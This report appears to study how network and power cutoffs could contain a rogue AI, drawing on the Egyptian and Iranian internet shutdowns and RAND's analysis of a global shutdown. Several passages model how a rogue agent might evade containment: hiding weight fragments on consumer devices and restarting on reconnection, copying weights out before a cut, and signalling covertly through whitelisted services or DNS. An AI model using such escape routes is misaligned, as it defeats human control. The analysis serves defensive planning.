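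Containment also requires authorities to reach the infrastructure the system depends on. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system might have spread to consumer devices, which restrictions on data centres and networks may miss. Barnett has the same worry about dangerous models whose weights are public, because these can run on unmonitored clusters.

A cutoff can disable a containment measure that depends on the service being cut. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread around the world in 2017. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web domain and stopped if it got an answer, so putting a working website there halted the outbreak. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, warned that the program would not stop on machines that could not reach the site. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet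 outage* later raised the possibility that an outage could revive the program, at a time when hundreds of thousands of computers may still have been infected.

The safer design is for a robot to stop when it loses its signal. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic authorization from human-controlled infrastructure, with the requirement built into their hardware or firmware. A network cut would then stop a robot even if its model ran on board. It would also stop every harmless robot with the same requirement, and it would not stop machines built without it.

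### What happens on reconnection

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralizing the threat "resets the clock". Saved copies of the AI can start again, and copies still running regain their connections. Similarly, after Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown ended, infected computers there joined a coordinated scan of the internet.

Cleaning the affected machines may not be enough either. In January 2021, police seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers that sent huge amounts of spam. In April, they removed the malware from all the infected machines. The network was running again almost ten months after the seizure, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Anyone restarting an open-weight model can use one of the many copies that other people hold legally.

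A capable system might also prepare to restart after being shut down. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an agent hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that containment is easing, the program restarts the agent across those devices. Storing the pieces would be fairly easy, since a 1 TB model split among 10,000 devices takes up only 100 MB on each. Running the model across them would be much harder. Gruetzemacher concedes that this might require too much computation and be too slow, and the agent would first need access to all those devices. Reassembling the model on one rented server would be more practical, so hosting companies would be a sensible place to look for it during a reopening.

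Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities who have stopped a system by cutting power could disable the networks before turning the power back on. The computers would then restart in isolation, and technicians could inspect them before reconnecting them. This would be slow. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, notes that internet shutdowns contain a rogue AI without eradicating it and leave people to coordinate the eradication offline. To be nearly certain of stopping the AI, governments would have to replace the network and computing equipment or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

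If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, deleting the weights from its servers achieves little. The agent's instructions, stored records, passwords and money are harder to replace. Changing the passwords and closing the accounts while the network is down would leave a restarted copy with far fewer resources.

### How much use a cutoff would halt

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI use a cutoff would halt:

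share of use halted = d × c × (1 − s).

Here d is the share of use that depends on the infrastructure, c is the share of that dependent use which the cut reaches, and s is the share of the affected use that finds a substitute. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

| Use and cutoff | d | c | s | Share halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-served models, network cut | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
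| Offline models, network cut | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Cloud-served models, network cut, many users with a local model ready | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Offline models, power cut | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

A network cut would halt only 5% of the use of offline models, even if it reached every user and nobody found a substitute. A power cut can halt much more because every model needs electricity, though batteries and solar panels can substitute for grid power.

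The value of s will probably rise over time. Few people may have a local model installed on the first day of a network cut, but a month later many could have copied one from a friend. Repeated shutdowns would also give people a reason to prepare. The formula counts people who switch to a local model as unaffected, even though that model may be considerably worse than the hosted one they lost.

Agents that copy themselves could recover after 77% of activity was halted, because the surviving 23% would need to double only a little more than twice to return to the original number. They couldn't spread over the network while it was down, but they could start again as soon as it came back.

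A cutoff may also halt a different share of harmful use than of all use. Suppose 90% of all use is cloud-served and 10% is offline. With the values in the first two rows, a network cut would halt about 70% of all use, but only about 40% of harmful use if harmful use were split evenly between cloud and offline. The actual split is unknown. Companies that host models can count requests, but Tse and colleagues note that developers who publish weights can no longer observe how people use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that this lack of central monitoring makes it harder to identify effective points of intervention.

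## How Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2019 cut off the internet

In January 2011, the Egyptian government took most of the country off the internet for five and a half days. In November 2019, the Iranian government did much the same for about a week. Both were trying to suppress protests. Researchers outside the two countries recorded the shutdowns network by network, and their measurements show fairly precisely how quickly a shutdown takes effect, how much traffic still gets through and which users keep their access.

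### Withdrawing routes and filtering packets

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which belong to internet providers, companies, universities and government agencies. Data travels between them in packets, each labelled with its source and destination addresses. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, use these announcements to keep a table of the best path to each range of addresses.

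These ranges are called prefixes, because all the addresses in one start with the same bits. An address in IPv4, the older and still very common format, has 32 bits. A prefix that fixes the first n of them covers

number of addresses = 2^(32 − n).

For example, 132.239.0.0/17 fixes 17 bits and covers 32,768 addresses, from 132.239.0.0 to 132.239.127.255.

*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) describes three ways to cut a country off. The crudest is to switch off or unplug equipment, but someone usually has to go to each site. Another is for a provider to change its routers' settings so that they withdraw its prefixes, or blocks of addresses, by telling neighbouring networks that those addresses are no longer reachable. The neighbours pass this on until routers around the world have no path to them. This takes a little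 while because routers keep telling one another about changing paths as the withdrawal spreads, according to RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January*.

The third method is packet filtering. The provider keeps announcing its prefixes, but its routers discard packets according to a rule, such as blocking all packets going abroad except those from a list of approved addresses. Filtering is more selective than withdrawal. It is also harder to detect, because anyone can watch BGP announcements, but detecting a filter requires sending test packets or monitoring traffic from the affected networks.

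Withdrawing a prefix removes the rest of the world's path to its addresses but may leave a path for outgoing traffic, while a filter can block traffic in both directions.

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt had about 80 million people and 23 million internet users when protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. Two days later, the government appeared to have ordered providers to shut down all their international connections, as Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, reported that night. Dainotti and colleagues later reconstructed the shutdown from public records of BGP announcements:

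| Time (GMT) | Egyptian IPv4 prefixes |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 20:00 | 2,928 visible |
| 20:24 | First 15 disappear, all from one provider |
| Next two hours | Losses reach 236 |
| From 22:12 | About 2,500 more disappear within 20 minutes |
| 23:30 | 176 still visible |
| 31 January, 20:46 | 83 of the survivors disappear almost simultaneously |
| 2 February, 09:29 | First prefixes return |
| 09:56 | More than 2,500 are back |

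The 20 minutes measure only how long the order took to carry out. Dainotti and colleagues caution that the records do not show when the decisions behind it were made, so the preparation may have taken much longer.

The last step probably required only a simple change to the instructions in the companies' networking equipment, Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported. Few companies had to make the change. The three largest networks held 2,225 of 2,903 prefixes, or 77%, according to a count by provider in CircleID (2011). The state also dominated the physical infrastructure. Most of the undersea cable circuits that served Egypt led to one building, the Ramses Exchange. It was the main connection facility of the state-controlled telecommunications company and also housed the region's largest internet exchange.

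Important links between Europe and Asia run through Egypt, which made withdrawing Egyptian prefixes more attractive than cutting cables. The withdrawal disconnected Egyptian customers without interrupting other countries' traffic, and Cowie found that the links between Europe and Asia seemed unaffected.

The 83 prefixes that lasted until 31 January belonged to a provider whose customers included the stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank. Dainotti and colleagues mention unconfirmed speculation that it stayed online because of these customers. Other gaps in the shutdown look accidental. Egypt's visible prefixes in IPv6, the newer address format, all stayed up. The researchers think the operators most likely overlooked them, since hardly anyone used IPv6. Some of the state provider's own IPv4 prefixes also stayed up, and on 1 February computers in at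 least three of them answered test messages from Italy.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that the shutdown cost Egypt about $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* notes that this figure covers only lost telecommunications and internet revenue, not losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres. The shutdown did not stop the protests and may have brought more people onto the streets before Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

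### Worm traffic from unreachable addresses

Dainotti and colleagues also observed some of the traffic Egyptian computers were sending. They used a "network telescope" run by the University of California San Diego, a block of mostly unused addresses that makes up 1/256 of the IPv4 range. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send packets there, so what arrives comes mainly from malicious software, misconfigured machines and the side effects of attacks. The researchers identified each packet's country and provider from its source address.

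Most of the Egyptian packets seemed to come from the Conficker worm. Infected machines looked for other machines to infect by sending packets to random addresses, some of which belonged to the telescope. The researchers identified these packets by their size and destination port, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the worm sent them.

When the prefixes disappeared, this traffic fell sharply but did not stop. Some of it came from prefixes that were still visible. The rest came from networks that could still send packets abroad, although the outside world could no longer reach them. An infected computer in such a network would address a packet to a random machine abroad. Its provider's router still had a path to that machine because foreign networks had not withdrawn their prefixes, and the international link still worked, so the packet could reach California. The first router with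 no path back to Egypt would have dropped any reply.

The measurements can't separate the two sources exactly, and traffic from the provider with the 83 prefixes stopped when those prefixes disappeared. But in at least part of the country, the software kept running and some of its output still crossed the border.

One-way output was of little use for spreading the worm, which had to exchange messages with a machine to infect it. It was no use for running a botnet, a group of infected computers that acts on commands from a controller. The coordinated scan began elsewhere on 31 January, but infected Egyptian computers joined only after the shutdown, apparently because they could not receive the command until their connections returned on 2 February.

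An AI agent would mostly be in the botnet's position, because nearly everything it does online depends on getting replies. It could still send text blindly to a receiver that someone had set up abroad beforehand, repeating each packet in case some got lost.

Filtering outgoing packets closes this gap, and Libya's government turned to filtering within weeks. Nearly all of Libya's connections went through one state-owned network. On the night of 18 February 2011, that network withdrew 12 of the country's 13 prefixes. The next night it withdrew them again and restored them after about an hour, but traffic stayed down until morning, apparently because a filter was now blocking it. A third shutdown, in March, lasted nearly four days and used only filtering, while every route stayed announced. A few packets still arrived from a handful of small networks, possibly because the government wanted to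 keep certain sites connected.

### Iran's domestic network

Iran had its first nationwide shutdown during the protests of 2009. A complete cut is expensive for a government because it also disconnects banks, ministries and businesses. To avoid this, Iran built the National Information Network, a domestic network of data centres, servers and services that can run while the country is cut off from the global internet. When someone in Tehran uses a website hosted in Iran, the data doesn't have to pass through an international gateway, so closing the gateways doesn't affect that connection.

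The network took years to build. In March 2010, the government gave public organisations six months to move their websites to Iranian hosts, according to *Iran* (2020), a report by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. An official announced the network in 2011, and it opened in August 2016, according to OONI's *Iran’s nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019). US sanctions helped the project. American companies stopped hosting sites with Iran's ".ir" ending, which pushed their owners towards domestic hosts, and Iranian officials argued that the United States might one day cut the country off altogether.

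In January 2019, Iran's government announced that it would disconnect the country from the internet to test whether domestic payments would keep working. It cancelled the test after widespread opposition, but disconnected the country ten months later.

### Iran, November 2019

On 15 November 2019, Iran's government raised the price of rationed fuel by 50% and of other fuel by 300%, and protests began almost immediately. That evening, people in Mashhad and other cities began losing their internet connections. At about 17:30 the next day, the three big mobile operators went offline, and almost all other providers followed within five hours. By 22:15, connectivity had fallen to 7% of its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (2019). It reached 4% on 19 November, when some of the last working networks went down.

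Iran's internet providers reached the outside world through five gateways, all run by two state bodies, so the government could have cut access by closing them. Instead, the National Security Council ordered the shutdown, and the communications regulator passed the order to individual providers, who never challenge such orders. ARTICLE 19 explains that closing the gateways would have been more destructive and costly. Sending orders to providers let the government keep some connections open.

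Iran's providers carried out the order in different ways. The mobile operators withdrew their routes, and a third of the country's visible address space disappeared at once. The Information Technology Company, another large network, kept announcing all its routes but stopped almost all traffic, which suggests filtering. OONI found that more than half of Iran's routes stayed visible throughout the blackout. BGP data had revealed most of Egypt's shutdown, but anyone relying on it alone in Iran would have badly overestimated how many people were online.

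Most domestic services worked after some early glitches. People could use their banks, order a taxi through the Snapp app, navigate with Balad and send messages on Soroush. These services were harder to find, because Iran's search engines mostly took their results from Google and crashed without it. Providers hurriedly put up a directory of domestic sites and texted some customers about it. Filterwatch (2019), a publication that tracks Iranian internet policy, reported that many large cities and mobile operators had lost access to the domestic network as well.

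The domestic network reduced the economic damage but did not prevent it. KSL's *Iran net outage first to effectively isolate a whole nation* reports that NetBlocks estimated the cost at $300 million. Millions of people also lost access to online health care and education, according to the Internet Society's *Iran (Islamic Republic of)*.

### Who kept a connection in Iran

Some exemptions were deliberate. The central bank kept its access to the global internet. Universities had their own gateway, which mostly stayed up, but access varied by university. Students at Shahid Beheshti University never lost access, while Sharif University went offline on the first day. The University of Tehran's dormitories stayed connected for several days, and many students believed the university was afraid of provoking them.

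Others found ways around the block. OONI's tests showed that servers rented from Iranian hosting companies could reach both users inside Iran and the internet outside, so people could use them as relays. Instructions circulated on Telegram, and some users said the connections were slow. OONI also found that some providers still sent website name lookups abroad. In theory, a program could send small amounts of data very slowly by hiding it in those lookups.

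On 20 November, the regulator began to restore access through a whitelist of permitted users. In the first phase, set out in a text message, providers could reconnect companies, universities, government offices, police forces, news agencies and several other kinds of organisation, except in areas of unrest. They could not reconnect home users anywhere. The university in Tabriz qualified, but the one in Ahvaz did not. Each organisation needed a fixed internet address, which providers had to report to a network security centre.

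The whitelist had an obvious weakness, which was acknowledged in the message. Large providers sell connections to smaller ones but can't tell what the smaller providers' customers do. A large provider could therefore approve all of a smaller provider's fixed addresses at once, as long as the smaller provider promised by contract to apply the same policy.

According to NetBlocks, connectivity was only 22% of normal at midday on 23 November, a week after the near-total cut, but rose to 64% later that day. Most mobile users waited longer. The last providers returned on 27 November, though the blackout continued beyond that in provinces where protests persisted. Iran has since let providers connect directly to foreign networks, so future shutdowns may involve more companies, but the state still controls the physical cables and providers still have to obey its orders. Iran imposed another nationwide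 shutdown during Israeli air attacks in June 2025 (Sharifi, *A Day Later, Watchdog Says Iranians Still Largely Cut Off From Internet*) and more in 2026.

### Killings during the blackout

According to Amnesty International's *A Web of Impunity* (2020), Iranian security forces killed at least 304 people between 15 and 19 November 2019, more than 220 of them within 48 hours of the shutdown. By July 2022, Amnesty's updated list, *Iran* (2020), included 321 victims, some of them unidentified. Amnesty believes the true number is higher. Reuters' *Iran begins reconnecting internet after shutdown over protests* reported that the government had dismissed an early count of just over 100 as "speculative".

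The timing doesn't prove that the shutdown caused the killings, since the protests grew on the same day. But the shutdown did make the killings much harder to document. People could not send videos abroad or warn others, and the government could monitor the domestic messaging services. Amnesty needed months of research to establish the death count. A government that cut off a country to stop an AI system would leave its people just as unable to report abuses.

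### How a copied model would have fared

The 20 minutes Egypt took to disconnect would have been too short to move a large model out of the country. At one gigabit per second, an agent could have sent only 150 GB of a 1 TB model. In Iran, where the cuts spread over about a day, it could have sent several complete copies before its provider disconnected. The time limit matters mainly for a stolen or unreleased model, because an agent that runs on public weights would have to send only its own files, which takes seconds.

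The cuts reached most ordinary users. Egypt had lost 94% of its visible prefixes by the end of the first evening, and Iran's connectivity was down 96% at its lowest point. A prefix can cover a few hundred addresses or many thousands, so the Egyptian figure is not the share of people offline. Still, about 0.95 seems a reasonable value for the share of households' network-dependent use that a cut reaches.

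An internet shutdown would be much less effective in the places where an autonomous agent is likely to run. In Iran, some hosting companies, banks and businesses kept their connections. The whitelist restored access by location and type of organisation, with organisations before homes, so an agent on an approved company's server would have come back online with everything else there. Copies in Iran that were still cut off could have exchanged messages over the domestic network and used Iranian services. Copies outside the country would have lost only their contact with Iran.

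Both governments wanted to stop people from organising and sharing information, and could tolerate a few remaining connections if most protesters were offline. Responders to a rogue AI might have to close those connections too, even the ones used by banks and hospitals. Neither shutdown tested whether a government could find a particular program or contain it. The network telescope counted only the packets that reached it, so a program that stopped sending packets may still have been running.

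## AI use during Iran's internet blackouts of 2026

Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown and Iran's 2019 shutdown happened before ChatGPT existed. By 2026, hosted AI models were in everyday use around the world. Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet twice that year. The first blackout lasted most of January. The second began on 28 February and lasted almost three months, the longest Iran has had, according to DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026). The government was trying to control protests and wartime information, not AI, but these blackouts are the closest thing to a test of whether a national cutoff stops AI use.

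### The course of the two blackouts

Protests began on 28 December 2025. At first the government only slowed or cut connections in particular cities and districts, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. Filterwatch describes devices that appeared to be online but could send or receive almost no data. The nationwide cut came on 8 January, and the table shows what followed. Its percentages come from different monitoring groups, so they are only roughly comparable.

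| Date (2026) | What changed | Foreign traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Iran's IPv6 routes disappear, then nearly all traffic stops | Near zero |
| 17–18 January | Domestic services and Google Search start to return | Near zero |
| 27 January | More foreign services become reachable | About 25% of the level before the cut |
| 12 February | Partial access continues | 59% of that level |
| 28 February | Second nationwide cut, as US and Israeli strikes begin | Under 1% |
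| 2, 5 and 15 March | Remaining access shrinks in steps | Lower still |
| 26 May | Partial restoration | 40% of the year's peak |

The January shutdown went further than the one in 2019, when most of the domestic network kept working. This time the authorities also shut down the National Information Network, text messages and landlines. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, called it one of the most extensive shutdowns ever recorded. Filterwatch reports that a decentralised messaging app running on domestic infrastructure served at least hundreds of thousands of people, so some of that infrastructure must have survived.

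The second blackout is easier to time. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many of the world's websites, saw Iranian traffic collapse at about 07:00 GMT on 28 February and rise again at about 11:00 GMT on 26 May. Those times are 2,092 hours apart, and NetBlocks counted 2,093. The usual figure of 88 days includes the first and last dates. On the day of the reopening, nearly 92% of Iran's web requests came from Tehran, so access had not yet returned to most of the country.

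### From a blacklist to a whitelist

For more than a decade, Iran's censors mostly used a blacklist, which blocked chosen foreign sites and left the rest of the internet reachable. A whitelist blocks everything foreign except what has been approved. ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist* explains that the National Information Network made the switch to a whitelist practical by keeping domestic services running.

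The authorities also had to change how they cut access. Iran's IPv4 routes stayed in place during both blackouts, and Cloudflare concludes that the authorities stopped the traffic by filtering or whitelisting. Doug Madory of the network analysis company Kentik, quoted in TechRadar's *Not just censorship, it's digital isolation*, considers this the key to the new system. While a route stays up, the provider can reconnect one customer, or allow one website, by changing a filter rule. The authorities withdrew the newer IPv6 routes, however, which pushed the remaining traffic onto IPv4, which their inspection equipment monitors better.

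A whitelist can approve services, such as Google Search, for everyone to use, or it can approve particular people. Iran has a database that links each SIM card to a national identity number and another that registers devices, so an operator can give two customers on the same network different access. ASL19 also describes a leaked plan to reopen the internet in stages, in which operators reconnect foreign networks only after installing filters for particular protocols, domains and address ranges.

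Some of this predates 2026. Niere, Lange and Somorovsky (2026) were already measuring Iran's censorship when the June 2025 shutdown began. They found that the filtering changed before and after the shutdown, which suggests preparation.

### ChatGPT on the whitelist

On 28 January, Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* listed the foreign services that the authorities were allowing, including ChatGPT, GitHub, Google, Bing, Gmail, Outlook, Google Maps, the main app stores and PlayStation. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X were not on the list. Access varied by region and provider, so some people probably could not reach even the approved services.

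The government was therefore allowing access to hosted AI while cutting off the global internet. Someone had to add ChatGPT to the whitelist, whereas a site may escape a blacklist because the censors overlooked it. Filterwatch sees the whitelist as a compromise, meant to restore the parts of the internet that businesses need while keeping social media blocked. Filterwatch does not explain why ChatGPT in particular qualified, but the obvious reason is that it is useful for work. A chatbot may also worry censors less than Telegram does, because protesters can't use it to broadcast to one another.

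Two weaker sources support the finding. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives* reported that Google, ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek were among the few sites still reachable after more than 400 hours of the blackout, which would be about 25 January. *report of state*, a post on voidr3aper-anon's anonymous technical blog, listed the same three as reachable with unspecified restrictions. The two may share a source, so they may not be independent evidence.

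Whitelisting alone was not enough to make ChatGPT usable, because OpenAI doesn't serve Iranian addresses. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude have been closed to Iranian users since launch because of US sanctions. It also reports that Iran's communications ministry had bypassed the ChatGPT block in the network infrastructure, so people could use the app normally. It is unclear whether this workaround was already running in January, but at least some people must have been getting answers by then, since AI-Radar complains that ChatGPT would not help users evade censorship.

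Many people seem to have used the workaround later. By June, two weeks after the second blackout, Azerbaijan had jumped to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use. Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026) attributed the jump to Iranian traffic that passed through Azerbaijan and was counted as Azerbaijani. In October, while the internet was open, the app began showing users with Iranian addresses a message that their country was not supported. This blocked their access to ChatGPT, as the January blackout had until the authorities approved the service, but didn't affect the rest of the internet. Users could still appear to be elsewhere with a VPN, which sends traffic through a server in another country.

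The January list also makes total traffic a poor guide to AI use. On 27 January, about three quarters of Iran's normal foreign traffic was still missing, but much of that traffic is video, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text. The share of network-dependent use that the cutoff reached (c in the rough formula for how much use a cutoff halts) was probably close to 1 for hosted AI in the second week of January. By the end of the month, it may have been close to 0 for ChatGPT users on the better-connected providers, even though the country as a whole was mostly offline.

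Because GitHub was approved, people with access could have used it to install free programs that run local models. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading model weights, was not on Filterwatch's list. GitHub and Gmail also accept text and files from users, so an AI agent with an account on either could have used it to exchange messages with copies of itself abroad.

### Hosted AI after 28 February

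It is not known whether ordinary Iranians could still use ChatGPT during the second blackout, but indirect evidence suggests that most could not. Google Maps had been on the January list, but in early March DW reported that navigating with it had become impossible and that only the domestic network was available. The January list therefore did not carry over unchanged. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) adds that foreign platforms still on a whitelist failed intermittently.

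Access then got worse for people who had special permission. According to Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026), on 13 March a senior official restricted the privileged SIM cards that oil ministry staff used for important transactions. Business figures, athletes and journalists with similar cards also reported losing their connections, days after a government spokesperson had said that people who spread the government's message would stay connected. On 15 March, outgoing traffic from the large mobile operator MCI dropped to almost nothing.

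Later in the spring, the government began to reopen access for paying businesses. A service called Internet Pro sold a connection to the global internet to startups, technology companies, retailers and members of the Chamber of Commerce, among others. DW reported that the first 50 GB cost about $11. The operator identified each user by national identity number and mobile number. Sites such as Instagram and YouTube stayed blocked for many users.

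A 50 GB data allowance would barely constrain AI use. A 500-token answer is about 2 KB. Even if the app's other data made that a hundred times larger, the allowance would cover 250,000 answers. An approved company whose staff could get past OpenAI's own block could have used hosted AI more or less as before, and so could an agent running on its computers. Everyone else probably lost nearly all access to hosted AI, unless they could find and afford a way around the blackout.

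### Local models and AI hosted in Iran

A model already on a laptop would have kept working through both blackouts, but there is very little evidence of how many Iranians had one. The main published source on local models in the blackouts is a short AI-Radar article, which calls Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, running on local hardware, a valuable resource. It appears to summarise someone's first-hand account, but it doesn't identify the user, the computer or any task the models were used for. It therefore supports little more than the claim that someone found local models useful in January.

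The choice of models is plausible. At 4 bits per weight, they need about 6 GB and 4 GB, so either would fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. AI-Radar's claim that they provide uncensored information is more doubtful. Both came out in the spring of 2025, so they contained nothing about the protests, the shootings or the war, the subjects people most needed news about. The models would have been more useful for translation, programming and drafting.

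Few people probably switched to local models. Anyone who didn't have the files before 8 January had to get them from someone else or download them over a bad connection. In March, black-market data sometimes cost as much as 1 million tomans a gigabyte, at which price Qwen3 8B would have cost 4 million tomans to download. Once ChatGPT was back in late January, people who could reach it had less need of a weaker substitute. People mostly asked for connectivity. In Penpot's *Disconnected in Iran*, for example, a designer in Iran wanted help for projects that provide censorship-resistant internet access.

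The same files could have spread more cheaply on USB sticks. Filterwatch reports that volunteers installed tools, set up servers and shared files for others during the January blackout. In a survey after the June 2025 shutdown, 76% of respondents said they had helped others in some way. But these accounts concern messaging apps and censorship-evading tools, and none mentions AI model weights.

Even less is known about AI services hosted inside Iran. A model on an Iranian server should keep working when international connections are cut, but the domestic network was also down for more than a week in January and faltered again from 13 March. The messaging services Bale and Rubika went offline for many users, the ride-hailing company Snapp had repeated outages, and another messaging service began deleting files over 50 MB because it was short of storage. System administrators received urgent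 instructions to back up their data. Filterwatch also relays unverified reports that several data centres had shut down, including some linked to the cloud company ArvanCloud. Those shutdowns would have stopped any AI service running in the affected data centres.

### Satellite terminals and privileged connections

Satellite internet was the most important way around the blackout that did not depend on the government's permission. A Starlink terminal connects through satellites to the internet outside Iran, bypassing Iranian providers and gateways, so the government can't cut it off by ordering those companies to shut down access. Starlink is illegal in Iran, but Filterwatch found that terminals connected thousands of people in January, partly because owners shared them with neighbours and friends. One terminal can carry the text of many AI conversations at once, so it can serve more chatbot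 users than people watching video.

A government can try to jam satellite terminals by broadcasting noise on the frequencies they use, or by disrupting the GPS signals that help them find their position. Each jammer covers a limited area, so jamming is more practical over part of a city than over a whole country. Police can also search for the terminals and seize them.

On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the government would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, points out that this would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while Starlink terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. It interprets the statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people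 from buying terminals. That seems right, since no other official in the material it reviewed repeated the threat.

Other people stayed online because the government allowed it. "White SIM cards" give officials, loyalists and some professionals unrestricted mobile access. According to Filterwatch, the January shutdown initially cut off even these cards. State-aligned news agencies still kept posting abroad throughout, and the government adviser Mohammad Marandi gave high-quality video interviews to foreign broadcasters, which requires a better connection than using any hosted AI model. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found approved accounts posting steadily on X while most Iranians were offline.

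Merchants had a much more limited exemption. From mid-January they could use the global internet in designated parts of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce building if they showed their business cards, registered their devices' addresses and signed a promise not to misuse the connection. This kind of access would be the hardest for an autonomous agent to use, since it requires a person to be present with a registered device.

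Technically skilled users also got around the whitelist by setting up relays on approved address ranges and sending other foreign traffic through them. Any whitelisted service or company was therefore a possible route out for people who were not on the list. VPNs were a partial substitute, but most failed during the deepest cuts. One Iranian later recalled switching a VPN on for a minute, loading as many posts as possible and switching it off again to save data. A minute-long connection would be enough to send a chatbot a question and receive the answer.

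### What the blackouts cost

In January, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the blackout's cost at about 5 trillion tomans a day, roughly $35 million at the market exchange rate of the time. Over 18 days that came to 90 trillion tomans. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the second blackout's direct cost at $30–40 million a day, or $70–80 million with indirect losses. NetBlocks estimated the loss at $2.6 billion after 70 days, or about $37 million a day. If daily losses stayed at these levels until the end, the second blackout cost about $2.6–3.5 billion directly and $6–7 billion in all.

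These estimates come from people with an interest in the answer or from models of the whole economy, and the war makes them harder to check. Air strikes had destroyed factories, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and inflation was above 50%. Two large banks lost their online services for more than a week in March, but this may have been a precaution against cyberattacks rather than a result of the cutoff.

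The losses to people who worked online are easier to connect to the blackouts. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on connectivity, according to Hashemi. Online businesses' revenue fell by 50 to 90%, according to an estimate in DW, and some of those businesses disappeared. Iran lost tens of thousands of jobs during the war, partly because of the cutoff. Many of the people affected, such as women in villages who sold dried fruit or handmade clothes through social media, had no formal job and did not qualify for Internet Pro. During the bombing, people also needed the network to locate relatives, arrange evacuations and receive emergency alerts.

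The daily cost was similar to that of the 2019 blackout, which lasted about a week and cost around $40 million a day by NetBlocks' estimate. But this time the government kept the internet off for much longer. In January, officials had thought that online businesses could survive about 20 days of a total shutdown, yet the next one lasted more than four times that long. ASL19 argues that Internet Pro helped make this possible, because a government that keeps selected companies online can leave everyone else offline without paralysing the economy. Anyone trying to contain an AI system would face the same pressure to make exceptions, and hosted AI was among the first exceptions Iran made.

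## Whether the global internet could be shut down

The shutdowns in Egypt and Iran each cut off one country while the rest of the internet kept working. If an AI system had copies in dozens of countries, a national shutdown would disconnect only a few copies. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer considered whether the United States could shut down the internet everywhere.

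The paper considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: an internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, and AI programs built to fight the rogue one. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer wanted to know whether the "wild options" people suggest for such a crisis could work.

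The purpose of a shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and from coordinating its existing copies. The three ways to attempt it are withdrawing the routes between networks, disabling the system that turns website names into addresses, and disconnecting the sites and cables that join networks.

### Withdrawing routes between networks

Vermeer puts the number of separately run networks at about 200,000, well above the tens of thousands that announce routes at any one time. Nobody could get all of them to withdraw their routes at once, but a small group carries traffic for most of the rest. These Tier 1 networks own lines in many countries and can reach the whole internet without paying anyone, because they carry one another's traffic for free. *I Accidentally the Whole Internet* (2016), a study of the internet's robustness, cites an estimate of 10 to 20 Tier 1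 networks.

Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if every Tier 1 network withdrew all its routes at once. The networks could prolong the outage by ignoring other networks' route withdrawals, which keeps traffic flowing towards paths that no longer work. One of them did this by accident in 2020.

*Shaping the Internet* (2018) found that the Tier 1 networks held only about 10% of announced addresses themselves but could reach about 99%, either directly or through their customers. Not all of those addresses necessarily depend on the Tier 1 networks, because two customers of a Tier 1 network may also have a direct link to each other, which would survive a withdrawal. *Policy-Compliant Path Diversity and Bisection Bandwidth* (2016) found that a break between two Tier 1 networks could badly disrupt their direct customers, while large networks one level down had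 many other paths. *Topological Trends of Internet Content Providers* (2012), a five-year study, found that big content companies were increasingly bypassing the Tier 1 networks. These measurements are old, but they suggest that a withdrawal would leave clusters of networks whose members could still reach one another.

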